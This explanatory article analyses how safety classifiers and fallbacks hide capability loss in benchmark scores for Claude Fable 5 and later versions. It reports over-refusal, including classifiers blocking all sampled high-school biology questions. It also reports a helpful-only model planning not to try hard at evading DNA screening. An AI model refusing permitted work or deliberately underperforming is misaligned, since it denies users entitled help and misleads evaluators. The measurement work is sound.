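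Accuracy on answered questions is only a rough check of capability. If the 25 refused questions were the hardest, a model that had lost no capability should score above 80% on the rest, so a score that stayed at 80% would hide a real loss.

If a model refuses a task it can still do, anyone who gets around the refusal can use that ability. This is one reason for developers to add safeguards outside the model.

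### One model, with and without classifiers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners on June 9, 2026. The two have the same parameters, but Fable 5 also has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects and stop the model from answering them. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. Customers who use the API get a refusal by default but can turn on the same fallback.

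These classifiers are separate from safety training. Any effect of safety training on the model's abilities is present in both releases, so comparing them can't reveal damage from that training. The comparison does show how a safeguard can make a model much less useful to some users while barely changing its overall scores.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. With refusals counted this way, Fable 5's overall index score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But its score on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th.

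The drop on GPQA Diamond amounts to about 75 questions that Opus 4.8 had answered correctly. Fable 5 must have refused at least that many, more than a third of the test, so it answered at most about 123 questions itself. It got 110 right, an accuracy of at least 89%. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own tests, so the model clearly still had the scientific knowledge.

### Why the index barely moved

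Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) and its archived companion, the *Vals Multimodal Index* (2026), describe how the company weighted tests by the size of each industry in the American economy. In June 2026, finance made up about 59% of the index and coding the other 41%, so the index contained no science.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MMMU and Terminal-Bench 2.1 as the tests that the refusals mainly affected. Of these, only Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, was in the index. It made up a quarter of the coding score and so about 10% of the total. A loss of roughly two points on Terminal-Bench would explain the entire 0.22-point fall. If GPQA Diamond had carried the same 10% weight, it would have lowered the index by nearly four more points.

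Because the index left out the subjects that Fable 5 refused most, even a much larger loss in biology would not have changed it.

### What customers lose when another model answers

With the fallback on, Fable 5 scores almost the same as Mythos 5 on GPQA Diamond because Opus 4.8 is also very good at these questions. Anthropic considers the test saturated and plans to stop reporting it. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 differ more on the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a biology test, where they scored 46.1% and 40.0% respectively. The loss in cybersecurity is very large and deliberate. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

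Anthropic gives scores for both releases on four tests of coding and computer use, with Fable 5's fallback turned on.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

Only Terminal-Bench shows much difference between the two releases. Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 partway through 20.9% of its attempts there. If the other attempts went equally well for both releases, the success rate in those 20.9% must have been about 18 points lower than Mythos 5's, yet Opus 4.8 was only about 5 points behind Mythos 5 on the whole test. The classifiers may have blocked the tasks on which Mythos 5 has its biggest lead, or switching models partway through may cause failures. With only 89 tasks, luck could also explain part of the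 gap.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* also describes results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 took these over and passed 17.6% of them. On the tasks Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. GPT-5.5 did about as well on the whole exam (24.0%), which suggests that the refused tasks weren't unusually hard. Fable 5's published combined pass rate was 22.0%, which doesn't quite match the roughly 21% that the other figures imply.

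### Who gets the refusals

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that performance in those sessions was effectively the same as Mythos 5's. It also acknowledged that Fable 5 would fall back on most requests related to biology and chemistry. Both statements can be true if few people ask about those subjects. A biology student could encounter fallbacks in nearly every session while an accountant never encounters one. Artificial Analysis (2026), another company that tests models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions.

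A small anonymous study, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to Fable 5. Fable 5's safety classifiers blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The high-school biology sample has only 15 questions, but blocking all of them would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 80%. Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so the result may not hold for later versions of them.

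By contrast, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on Anthropic's own over-refusal test. That test covers different subjects from a science exam. Anthropic also ran it with the fallback active, so Opus 4.8 could still answer a blocked request, which then might not have counted as a refusal.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, defends the arrangement by arguing that Anthropic would not have given everyone Mythos 5, so the public's real alternative was to use Opus all the time. This fairly answers the complaint that Fable 5 leaves customers worse off than before. It doesn't change how much of the model's ability they are missing, which has to be measured against Mythos 5.

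One of the original safeguards, which covered the development of frontier language models, was harder to notice. Anthropic says it modified Claude's capabilities while the model was running. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the company's later apology for using invisible safeguards, which it called "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic replaced this safeguard with a visible fallback and warned that visible safeguards would cause more false alarms because people can work around them more easily. A tester who triggered the hidden version might have seen worse answers and no refusal, as they would if the model had lost the ability.

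### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

In September 2026, refusals remained frequent for Fable 5.1 on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Opus 5 was now a fallback model alongside Opus 4.8. The table compares scores with the fallbacks against scores that count every task a fallback helped with as a failure.

| Test | With fallbacks | Fallbacks count as failures |
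|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87 | 66.85 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29 | 54.33 |
| SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 |

The index fell by about one point, more than it had for Fable 5. Vals AI had changed the index's contents in August and raised Terminal-Bench's weight slightly, to about an eighth of the total. The six-point drop on Terminal-Bench accounts for roughly three-quarters of the fall.

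On SRE Bench, a fallback model helped with 195 of 262 tasks. The percentages imply that Fable 5.1 completed 28 of the 67 tasks it worked on alone (42%) and 32 of the 195 where a fallback model helped (16%). The blocked tasks may have been harder, so this doesn't show that the fallback models were worse.

Refusals also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on one biology benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi but 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code. Opus 5 usually refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi. Differences between harnesses may explain why Anthropic saw fallbacks in a fifth of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, while Vals AI's index implies a loss of at most about two points on the same test.

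Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026 and ranks first on the current Vals AI index with 70.06%. This score can't be compared with Fable 5's 75.14% because the index now includes harder tests, though it still has no science tests. The ranking gives only one score for each model, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5.2's classifiers block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did.

### Versions trained only to be helpful

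Developers also make versions of their frontier models that are meant not to refuse. Outsiders could compare these with the deployed models if they had the scores. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5 for part of its testing of whether the model could help with biological and chemical weapons, because a model that refuses dangerous questions can seem less capable than it is.

The Anthropic system card includes results from some of those weapons tests. It also compares the helpful-only version with Mythos 5 in about 1,450 simulated investigations each. The helpful-only version still took very few harmful actions on its own initiative. The two differed most in apparent wellbeing and in how well their actions matched their stated views. The helpful-only version sometimes said that a request was inappropriate and then helped anyway.

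The card has no such comparison for capability. Its main table of benchmark scores has columns for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but none for the helpful-only version. In a footnote, Anthropic says it expects the two versions' "risk-relevant capabilities to have been broadly similar". That may well be right, but Anthropic did not directly compare their performance in this area.

Even a full set of scores would be hard to interpret. The helpful-only version used in the weapons tests came from an earlier stage of training than the final model. Anthropic describes such versions as having their harmlessness safeguards "trained away", which suggests they went through safety training first. Removing refusals afterwards might not restore an ability that safety training had damaged, so a control run would have to branch off before safety training began.

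The removal wasn't complete either. In a sample of transcripts, Anthropic found six in which the helpful-only version considered refusing a task before deciding to help. In two others, its written reasoning showed that it planned not to try too hard to hide dangerous DNA sequences from screening. Anthropic thinks this had little effect on its conclusions about risk.

The company also says it gives some outside testers versions without harmlessness training, versions with it, or both. If any of those pairs started from the same checkpoint and had otherwise similar training, comparing their scores on ordinary mathematics, coding and science tests would provide much better evidence than comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5.
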